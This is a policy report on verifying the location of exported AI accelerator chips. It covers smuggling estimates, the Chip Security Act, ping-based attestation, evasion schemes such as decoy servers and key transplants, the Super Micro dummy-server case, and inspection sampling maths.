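# Chip substitution, decoy fleets and identity transplant in AI accelerator tracking

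## What does a chip location check prove, and what can substitution hide?

AI accelerators, which policy papers mostly call "AI chips", are processors for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and some other countries, but smugglers have shipped them to China anyway. Moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid is called diversion. Chip tracking is a group of proposals for detecting diversion after the sale, mostly by checking occasionally that each exported chip is still where its owner said it would be.

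An owner can try to cheat a location check by substituting something else for the registered, working accelerator the checker expects. The substitute could be a dead machine with the right labels, a small part taken out of the real device, or a cheaper chip under a better chip's name. Whether this works depends on what the check measures.

### Smuggling estimates and the Chip Security Act

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes statistics on AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so newer chips count as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

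Epoch AI estimated chip diversion from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected schemes. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of gray-market vendors by the volume each probably sells. The weak point is the detection rate. Epoch AI's median guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but it concedes that the evidence can't settle whether the true rate is nearer 10% or 80%.

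*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers only 2024. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled that year, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. The two medians are close, but Epoch AI modeled the Chinese side of its estimate largely on the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

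In an October 2026 statement, reported by the news site Infobae citing MIT Technology Review, Nvidia called the diversion found so far insignificant next to the capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count, in which the alleged cases alone equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, though most of those allegations haven't gone through a court.

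The main response in Congress is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense authorization bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The newest account, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* from early December, cites unnamed people who say Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed to enter the final defense package. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

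The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, according to the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department would choose the mechanism, and periodic on-site audits and electronic location checks would both qualify. Infobae lists sworn company declarations as another option and points out that the Act would only show where chips are. The Act contains no power to switch off a diverted chip.

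Industry has given mixed signals about whether the requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says people at Nvidia told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location.

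### The device and its record

An accelerator is built around one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The manufacturer seals the dies and fast memory into a package, then mounts the package on a circuit board. A server builder puts several boards, often eight, into one machine. Customs officers and inspectors mostly see boxes, servers and boards, but the computing power that export rules regulate comes from the dies and memory working together.

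A registry records which chip identities exist, who holds them and where they should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a possible entry with a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, and the site or country where it runs. Mobile networks already do something similar when they compare the unique number each handset sends with a list of stolen phones.

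No such registry of accelerators covers US exports today. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, holds license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a given data center now. They propose that BIS build a central registry of serial numbers and owners. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. Resales are common, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone installs it.

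A registry can identify a chip by its serial number or by a device key. A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence of identity because anybody can print a sticker. A device key, which is much stronger evidence, is a secret number unique to one chip that the chip uses to sign messages. A checker can verify the signature without learning the secret. Attestation is a signed answer of this kind, which a device uses to prove its identity and state to someone far away. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors screen chips by serial number and then confirm with attestation from a powered-on chip.

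### Timing the answer

Ping-based location verification adds a timing measurement to attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the exchange. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge. The chip signs a response with its device key and returns it. The server checks the signature and records how long the whole exchange took.

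The time gives an upper limit on distance, because no signal outruns its medium. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the signal speed, the distance *d* to whatever answered satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In 1 millisecond it can travel about 200 km there and back, so an answer that arrives within that time came from at most about 100 km away. The server times the round trip on its own clock, so the check doesn't depend on a clock near the chip. Processing time can only loosen the limit. If the chip needs 2 milliseconds to produce its signature, the limit grows by 200 km.

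Export regulators usually need to know whether a chip could be in a forbidden country. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, the Chinese port across the Yellow Sea, so a chip that answers a Seoul landmark in less than 6 milliseconds over fiber can't be in Qingdao. A slow answer shows almost nothing. IAPS gives an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai of about 356 milliseconds, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 km, which is farther apart than any two points on Earth. Both IAPS and O'Gara and colleagues conclude that a regulator should treat a slow answer as a failure to rule out the forbidden place.

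An attacker can also target the timing itself. Many geolocation methods estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of using the hard limit set by the speed of light in fiber. A private fiber line is faster than the ordinary internet and can throw off these estimates. IAPS estimates that leasing a strand from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km, would cost very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Private fiber can't beat the hard limit, but a radio link could. A regulator can close that gap by basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. However, many chips that are where their owners say they are would then fail to answer fast enough. Based on trials with real ping times, IAPS thinks this might happen in more than half of cases.

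### Three claims in one answer

A passed check joins three separate claims:

- The place claim is that something within the computed distance of the server answered.
- The identity claim is that the thing which answered is the device that the registry lists under that key.
- The compute claim is that this device is a complete, working accelerator of the listed model, so that the registered computing power is there too.

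The timing measurement supports only the claim about location, which is fairly strong. The server sends a new challenge each time, so nobody can prepare the signature in advance. A relay box next to the landmark doesn't help, because it would have to forward the challenge to wherever the key is and wait for the reply, so the timing locates the key.

The identity claim assumes that the key has never left its chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that if an owner can read the key and load it onto another chip that runs the same protocol, that chip can sit in a permitted place and answer the landmarks, so the check no longer shows where the original chip is. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract such keys, and a data center's owner has that access for years.

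The protocol provides no evidence for the compute claim, because signing a short message takes almost no computing power. If the part that signs still runs, an accelerator with dead memory would presumably return the same signature as a healthy one, and so would the signing part alone with a little supporting hardware. O'Gara and colleagues list attacks that manipulate response times, interfere with landmarks, or tamper with chips to get their keys. These threaten the place and identity claims. The list doesn't include a genuine key that returns valid responses from a machine that can't do the work.

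Other mechanisms that the Chip Security Act might accept provide uneven evidence of a chip's location, identity and computing power. An inspector who walks through a data center has excellent evidence of location, but her evidence of identity may be no better than a sticker, and she learns about computing power only if she has someone switch the machines on. A company's sworn declaration supports all three claims equally, but only with the company's word. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews a co-author of the CSET report, whose team evaluated whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

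Even when all three claims are true, the wrong person may be using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or be part of a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. No location check distinguishes the two. Rented access to chips abroad is a separate problem from substitution, and Epoch AI excludes it from its smuggling figures.

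### The accounting rule

Every diverted chip leaves an identity behind. Either something must keep answering for that identity, or the identity must never have entered the registry.

Suppose that a company registers 1,000 accelerators at a site in Malaysia and ships 400 of them to China. At the next check, 600 identities respond and 400 don't. The company could say the 400 chips broke, but that many failures would be implausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year. The company could more plausibly say that the chips haven't arrived yet. Pings can't reach an accelerator in a shipping container or a warehouse, so it's normal for chips not to respond between export and installation. After that period, each of the 400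 unresponsive identities is a lead tied to a named buyer.

Reporters have already found a gap of this sort without a registry. According to press figures that Epoch AI uses, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 were diverted. Customs data show a similar mismatch. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Totals like these can show that something is missing, but not which units or who sold them. A registry of chip identities could, which gives smugglers a reason to make each diverted chip appear to be in place.

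There are three main ways of doing that. The place claim stays true in each of them.

| Attack | What is at the declared site | Claim that fails | How the count balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | A replica or dead machine, or what remains of the registered device without its computing power | Compute; identity as well if it is a replica | Something still passes for the registered chip |
| Identity transplant | Other hardware carrying the diverted chip's identity | Identity, and compute with it | The old identity still answers |
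| False part | A lesser or counterfeit part that the registry lists as the real model | Compute | The diverted chip's own identity was never registered |

A decoy is hardware that stays at the declared site to satisfy checks while the expected computing power is elsewhere. The cheapest kind is a shell with copied labels, like the non-working server replicas that US prosecutors describe in the Super Micro smuggling case of 2026. To use one, a smuggler needs a site and some advance warning of an inspection, so Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the Act's audit provision, which doesn't require unannounced inspections. CNAS thinks one major smuggling route is front companies that operate real cloud services, buy in bulk and re-export only a portion. Such a firm already has a plausible building to show inspectors. But a shell has no key, so it can't answer a ping, and anyone who tries to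 run a workload on it will immediately discover that it doesn't work.

To pass a signed check, the stand-in must contain the diverted chip's own key. This requires an identity transplant, in which someone moves the identity-bearing part to other hardware or copies the key across. A transplant takes physical access and specialist skill, and moving parts may leave marks on the hardware. If someone copies the key and the diverted chip keeps the original, two devices share one identity, and the scheme is exposed if both ever answer a landmark.

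A smuggler can also make the substitution before the good chip is registered, by registering a weaker or counterfeit part under its description and sending the good chip to China. Later location checks still get a response, because the registered part is the one responding. The manufacturer's production records include a chip that nobody registered, but a regulator can find it only if the registry is built from those records rather than from buyers' declarations.

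## How have fake servers and swapped labels passed inspection?

The best-documented decoy scheme comes from a criminal case against three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators. A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was then on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors refer only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Super Micro identified itself the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and said it isn't a defendant.

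### The alleged decoys in the Super Micro case

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to Taiwan, often after assembling them in the US, and then delivered them to the company, which allegedly hired a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025. The department gives a figure for those sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they were worth at least $510 million.

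To hide the missing machines, the defendants allegedly placed thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where the buyer claimed to store its purchases. Super Micro's compliance staff audited one rented warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same replicas reappeared for a later visit by the US Commerce Department. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates this visit to December 2025 and calls it a post-shipment verification, an official check that exported goods are with their declared buyer. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty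 in scheme to divert AI servers* reports the allegation that Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

It isn't clear that the replicas passed both the August audit and the Commerce inspection. Gerut (2026) writes in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that the replicas were there "to fool" the inspection, while the Justice Department describes only an attempt to pass it. The evidence that they passed the August audit is better, though indirect. If the same replicas were still in use in December, the auditors probably hadn't recognized them.

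Besides stickers, the alleged scheme required the Southeast Asian company to obtain thousands of convincing cases and rent warehouses to hold them. According to Fortune (2026), the group also allegedly organized a team on site to set up the replicas and arranged its meals. When Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift them. Chang is accused of managing access during audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it seem the buyer had enough data-center space for its servers. All this work leaves evidence such as video, messages and rental contracts, and it involves many people who could talk.

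Only Sun has pleaded guilty. In October 2026 he admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang hasn't appeared in court. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

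The servers in that warehouse were identified by serial numbers on their boxes and cases, so a replica with the right sticker passed for a server and all the accelerators inside it. A signed reply would have exposed the replicas immediately, because a non-working machine can't sign anything. A sticker check also misses accelerators removed from a genuine server, because the label identifies only the server. A signed reply would have revealed their absence, since device keys belong to the accelerators themselves.

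### Cases without a decoy

Most alleged smugglers don't seem to have needed fake hardware. In the same month as the Super Micro indictment, federal prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English by criminal complaint. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. He signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China and later paid more than $20 million toward them.

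In this case, a Thai company was allegedly named as the buyer in place of customers in China. The server seller found it "odd" that emails about the compliance review copied Zheng, whose firm was in China, but nobody from the Thai company. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. Neither this purchase nor a later attempt to order 500 servers went through. A signed reply from the chips would not have helped, because none reached a site where they could send one.

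The order gives a rough idea of the price of the server each decoy replaced in the Super Micro case. At $170 million for 750 servers, each cost about $227,000. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy around 11,000 servers, though the actual number is probably lower because newer models cost more. Even an expensive replica would cost little compared with the real server.

In another case, from October 2026, the servers allegedly did leave the US. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of a technology company's owner, whom IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) names as Greg Lui. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork to get the servers out of the country and shipping them through Malaysia and Singapore. If a registry had listed the servers at an address in either country, a signed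 check some weeks after delivery would have shown that they weren't answering from there.

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a system made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, was running in a Shanghai data center with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. On November 30, Gigabyte said it had traced the numbers to servers it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Gigabyte traces Nvidia AI servers found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte had required written assurances from customers against diversion, and it said it didn't know how the servers had reached Shanghai.

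Nobody has publicly described decoys of these servers in Malaysia, and there may have been no inspection to fool. The numbers were accurate and were traced back to the customer nearly a year after the shipment. A ping-based check would have flagged the problem much sooner if the device keys had stayed with their chips. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur over fiber. If the owner left the chip offline, the missing reply would be the lead to investigate.

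### Switching on a sample

An inspector who counts boxes gets evidence about boxes. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to confirm a serial number with attestation from a powered-on chip would have been enough to deal with the alleged replicas, and inspectors wouldn't have to switch on every machine. A sampled check could run as follows:

1. The regulator draws serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's shipping records.
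2. The owner learns which numbers they are only when the inspector is on site.
3. Staff find each unit and switch it on, and the inspector sends it a new random challenge.
4. The accelerator signs the challenge with its device key, and the inspector compares the key with the one that the manufacturer recorded for that serial number.

An inspection can miss absent servers if the serial numbers to check come from the wrong source. If the inspector picks units from the shelves, she will never ask for a missing one. If she picks from the owner's inventory, the owner may have left out the servers that went to China. Comparing keys can also catch swapped labels. An owner who still has a few genuine servers could put the requested numbers on those, but each would sign with its own key, which belongs to a different number.

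Surprise makes staging harder. Prosecutors allege that Sun and the other broker relabeled replicas before the Commerce inspection, presumably to match the numbers the officer expected to see. They couldn't have done that if they had learned the numbers only on the day of the inspection. But surprise wouldn't have been enough without the signed reply, because the replicas allegedly existed months earlier and could have stood in the warehouse all year. Someone other than the owner, and probably other than the seller, also has to choose the inspector. In the Super Micro case, the alleged "friendly" auditor was working on an audit that the seller had started.

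The servers in that case were supposedly in a warehouse, which may not have enough power or cooling to run an AI server. An owner could give this as a reason not to switch anything on. Inspectors could move the sampled units to a suitable site or leave them unverified until the owner installs them. Either way, they ought to ask why $2.5 billion of hardware never leaves its boxes, since it earns nothing there.

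Inspectors can do some of this by video. They read out a serial number, watch staff find and start the unit, and check its signature on a challenge they have just sent. Because the challenge is new, staff can't play a recording of an earlier session, and because each server has its own key, inspectors can tell if staff bring the same working server back under another label. A room in Shanghai can look like a room in Malaysia on video, so a remote inspection also needs a timed reply to check the location, which an on-site inspection does not.

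Nvidia plans to combine software checks with continued on-site inspections at customers' facilities, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the company says runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, can check a GPU's authenticity, operational status and location. These checks would easily distinguish a replica from a working server. But the newspaper also cites TechCrunch's report that the software doesn't send its data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. If only the owner sees the results, the software would do little to deter a smuggler.

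### How many units to check

Suppose that a fraction *f* of an owner's registered units is missing, and an inspector draws one at random. The chance that it's present is 1 − f. If she draws *n* units independently, the chance that all of them are present is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability *P* of finding at least one missing unit is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To find how many checks give a chosen probability, solve for n and round up:

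n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

A 99% chance of finding at least one missing unit takes 44 random checks when a tenth of the units are missing (ln(0.01) / ln(0.9) = 43.7, rounded up), and 459 when 1% are missing (458.2, rounded up).

| Share missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 40% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
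| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

An inspector needs about 44 checks to find a 10% gap whether the owner has 5,000 units or 500,000, so sampling is a very efficient way to catch large owners who divert a lot. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the real servers had already left for China. If so, almost any server in the warehouse would have failed inspection, and turning one on would probably have been enough to expose the fakes.

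The formula overstates the number of checks needed at small sites because it allows the same unit to be picked twice. With 1,000 units and 10 missing, an inspector who never repeats a unit still needs about 370 checks, more than a third of the site, for a 99% chance of finding at least one missing unit. Finding the last few missing units by sampling takes almost as many checks as inspecting every unit.

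A smuggler can reduce the diverted fraction f by owning more hardware that it uses legitimately. Front companies that run real cloud services do this as part of their business. Regulators reduce f further if they sample the whole registry at once. Suppose one company holds 1% of all registered units and diverts 40% of them. Its missing units are only 0.4% of the registry, so regulators would need about 1,150 checks for a 99% chance of catching it. Ten checks at that company would give about the same chance. It makes more sense to sample each owner separately, with larger samples for owners who look suspicious.

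The number n should count units that could go missing independently. If smugglers take whole servers, the accelerators in an eight-accelerator server are all present or all absent, so switching it on gives eight signatures but tells the inspector about as much as one draw. Checking 44 accelerators in six servers is then closer to six independent checks than to 44.

Genuine hardware also fails. If an owner had the supercomputing center's failure rate of about 0.45% a year and kept a year's worth of dead units on site, a sample of 44 would include at least one of them about 18% of the time, and a sample of 459 about 87% of the time. So a regulator can't treat every unresponsive unit as proof of smuggling, but it also can't take the owner's word that a unit is broken, because a decoy would look broken too.

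### Recalling chips by serial number

A regulator can check whether an owner still has particular accelerators by issuing a return request, which names serial numbers at short notice and requires the owner to hand over those units or send them to a laboratory by a deadline. An honest owner can produce an accelerator even if it no longer works. Laboratory staff can also check things that an inspector in a data center has no time for, such as whether the package has been on another board. An inspector might use a return request only for units that failed to answer, or the regulator might include a few working units at random so that owners can't predict which ones they will have to return.

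The deadline has to be shorter than the time it takes to bring a diverted chip back. This is hard because air freight from China to Southeast Asia can take only a few days. But the smuggler would first have to get the chip from a buyer who has paid for it and may be using it, then remove it from the server and move it across a border without attracting attention. He might manage this for one chip, but it is much harder if the regulator asks for 20 at once, and he can't keep the right 20 nearby because the regulator picks them at random.

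A return request disrupts the owner more than a power-up does. Removing one accelerator can take the whole server out of service, and the loss could be larger in a system like the 72-chip one in Shanghai. The manufacturer could send a replacement before the owner returns the sampled part, and the registry would then have to record the exchange. Without advance replacements, regulators would probably make few return requests, which limits the n in the formula.

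Return requests also fail if the recipient checks only the label, because a relabeled replica would pass. The laboratory has to check the key in a working unit and examine the silicon in a dead one.

### When a fake passes the check

The formula treats a check as perfect: a missing unit always shows up as missing. If a replacement can pass, the inspector needs another term. Let *s* be the chance that one check recognizes a stand-in for what it is. Only a fraction s × f of draws now leads to a discovery, so

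P = 1 − (1 − s f)ⁿ

If every server in a warehouse is a replica (f = 100%) and a label check recognizes one replica in a hundred (s = 1%), then s × f is 1%, and an inspector needs 459 checks for a 99% chance of finding a fake. If the labels are perfect, s is zero, and so is P, the chance of finding a fake, for any number of checks n. The inspector could then examine every server and still report a full warehouse of genuine ones.

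Even this version is too optimistic, because it assumes that she gets a new, independent chance with each unit. Replicas from one workshop resemble each other. An inspector who doesn't notice anything odd about the first will probably not notice it about the fortieth either. If s is instead the chance that her method works on this kind of replica at all, then

P = s × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

and P can never be higher than s. Suppose that 10% of the units are replicas and her method has a 20% chance of working on them. Forty-four checks give her a probability of just under 20%, and 10,000 checks bring it no higher than 20%. She would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check.

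If the inspector switches on the unit and requests a signature, s rises to practically 100% for the non-working replicas that prosecutors describe. An identity transplant would lower s again, because she would count the missing chip as present every time she drew its substitute.

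## Where does an accelerator keep its identity?

A server carries identities in several places, from the sticker on its case to fuses inside the silicon. When somebody takes the server apart, each identity goes with a different piece of hardware. When an inspector receives a valid signature, it comes from the part that holds the signing key. If that part can work without the accelerator, it may be signing in Malaysia while the accelerator runs in Shanghai.

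### Labels and numbers stored on the board

Makers print or engrave serial numbers on the server's case, on the circuit boards inside it and often on the metal lid of the package. Like the stickers on the alleged Super Micro replicas, these numbers are easy to copy, and each identifies only the part it is on. A board keeps its sticker even after a technician removes the package. Smugglers also relabel the accelerators they divert. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes shell companies and distributors that legally import GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, after which the chips go to China under new labels.

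Accelerator boards have small memory chips that keep their contents without power. These chips hold start-up firmware, settings and usually a copy of the board's serial number, which management software can read without anyone opening the case. The serial number is convenient for counting a large fleet, but it's weak evidence of a board's identity. Someone with the right access may be able to overwrite it, and the software that reports it runs on the owner's computer, so the owner can change what it reports.

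*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security of Nvidia's H100, assumes that an attacker who controls the host computer can try to load new start-up firmware onto the GPU. The H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but the signature doesn't by itself protect a serial number stored next to the code. The number also stays behind if a technician moves the package to another board, so it identifies the board.

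### Security chips on the board

A security chip is a small processor that holds a secret key and signs with it but never releases it. The most common kind is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, found in most business laptops. Nvidia ships a switch tray, a unit of networking hardware, with a signing key already inside its TPM. Google designed its own security chip, Titan, for its servers.

A valid signature from a security chip proves only that the security chip is present. If a technician removed the accelerator package from the board, a security chip that only checks firmware might still give the right answers, since the firmware is usually stored in a separate memory chip on the same board. An owner could also move the security chip to a different board, and its identity would move with it.

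Nvidia's accelerators have had security chips for several years, though not always to hold the accelerator's identity. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the V100 checked that its firmware was authentic, the T4 added encrypted firmware, and the Ampere generation added an external microcontroller that reviews the firmware. Some H100 systems still have such a microcontroller. Gu and colleagues identify it as a chip made by Microchip and say it checks the firmware of the GPU's first security processor, which the GPU's own start-up code also checks. The H100's identity key is not stored in this microcontroller.

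A regulator can't tell from the phrase "hardware root of trust" whether an accelerator's identity is safe from a transplant. A root of trust is the part a device relies on first when it proves anything about itself. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers the company's switches and network cards, allows the root of trust to be either inside the device or outside it, a difference that matters a lot for tracking.

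### The key in the die

Nvidia burns a private key into each H100 at the factory using fuses, tiny links in the silicon that can't be changed back once set. According to Nertney, Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys every copy of the private key during manufacturing. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, also has a fused key and an on-die root of trust.

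Each GPU chip also contains a per-device identifier, which a checker can use to look up the certificate. The identifier isn't secret, so a copy of it proves nothing. The proof comes from the device key, and a remote check of an H100 goes roughly like this:

1. The checker generates a new random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the number into a report on its firmware and settings, signs the report and returns it.
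3. The checker follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root, and asks Nvidia's online service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the report's measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for that firmware.

A passed check shows that a chip holding this key signed the report after the checker sent its number, and that the chip was running firmware Nvidia recognizes. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors already contain the key needed for location checks. Regulators could therefore use the key to check the location of accelerators already installed.

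Trust in the certificate depends on how the key was handled in the factory. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on trust in the secure hardware supply chain, points out that whoever generates a key outside the chip and then burns it in can keep a copy. Nertney's remark about destroying copies implies that some exist for a while, and an outsider can't confirm that Nvidia destroys them all. This matters less for chip tracking than for Flashbots, which wants users not to have to trust the manufacturer, because a registry built from the manufacturer's production records already requires that trust.

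The chip's owner is a bigger problem. Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company running the data center. Nertney excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the H100 is meant to resist. Gu and colleagues exclude them too, because opening a modern package is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. A cloud operator has little reason to ruin expensive GPUs to read one customer's data. A smuggler who could extract keys would gain much more, since each key could hide a diverted accelerator.

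### What a signed report covers

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a checker learns from a verified report, including the GPU's model, a unique identifier, the versions of the driver and start-up firmware, and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. Most other entries record whether individual verification steps succeeded. The list has no entry for the board's serial number, the amount of working memory, the speed of the chip or its location.

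These omissions make sense for confidential computing. A customer who sends encrypted data to a GPU needs to know that the GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware, but not which board it is on. Gu and colleagues even assume that the operator may remove GPUs and reattach them elsewhere. Nvidia uses the same H100 package in several products, including a plug-in card and an eight-GPU board. A signed report alone would therefore look much the same after someone moved the package from one to the other, and the package's device key would still match its registry entry.

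One optional entry does describe a GPU's surroundings, by giving identifiers for its connections to the NVSwitch chips that link the GPUs in a server. If a registry had recorded these identifiers at installation, a later check could show that the GPU was now attached to different switches and had therefore moved between servers. But owners also move GPUs for ordinary reasons, such as repairs.

### SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

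The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is one of three standards that come up often in proposals for accelerator identity. It defines the messages one component uses to ask another for its certificates and signed measurements. Nvidia uses it for the H100 and for its recent switches and network cards. Because the answer may come from a root of trust outside the device, a rule that required only SPDM support would not specify where the key must be stored.

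DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a way of making a device's keys depend on its firmware. The device starts with a secret *u* fixed in the silicon. It measures the first firmware that can change, which gives a hash *m₁*, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It then combines the two with a one-way function *H*, and repeats the step for the next layer of firmware:

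k₁ = H(u, m₁)

k₂ = H(k₁, m₂)

Changing the firmware changes *m₁* or *m₂*, and with it the secrets derived from that value. Someone who learns *k₂* can't work back to *u*. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card follows this scheme. One of its certificates contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The H100 does something similar when it starts up. It derives the key that signs its reports from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and its fused device key signs the certificate for that report-signing key.

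This ties identity to firmware. A designer could use the same method to tie it to other hardware by adding an identifier from the board, *b*:

k₁ = H(u, m₁, b)

The package would then produce a different key on a different board, and a check against the registry would reveal the change. The strength of this protection depends on where *b* comes from. If *b* is a number in rewritable memory, an attacker could write the old number onto the new board. If it comes from a security chip with its own key, the attacker would have to move that chip too, or break it. A legitimate board replacement would also change the key, so the maker would need a way to certify the new combination.

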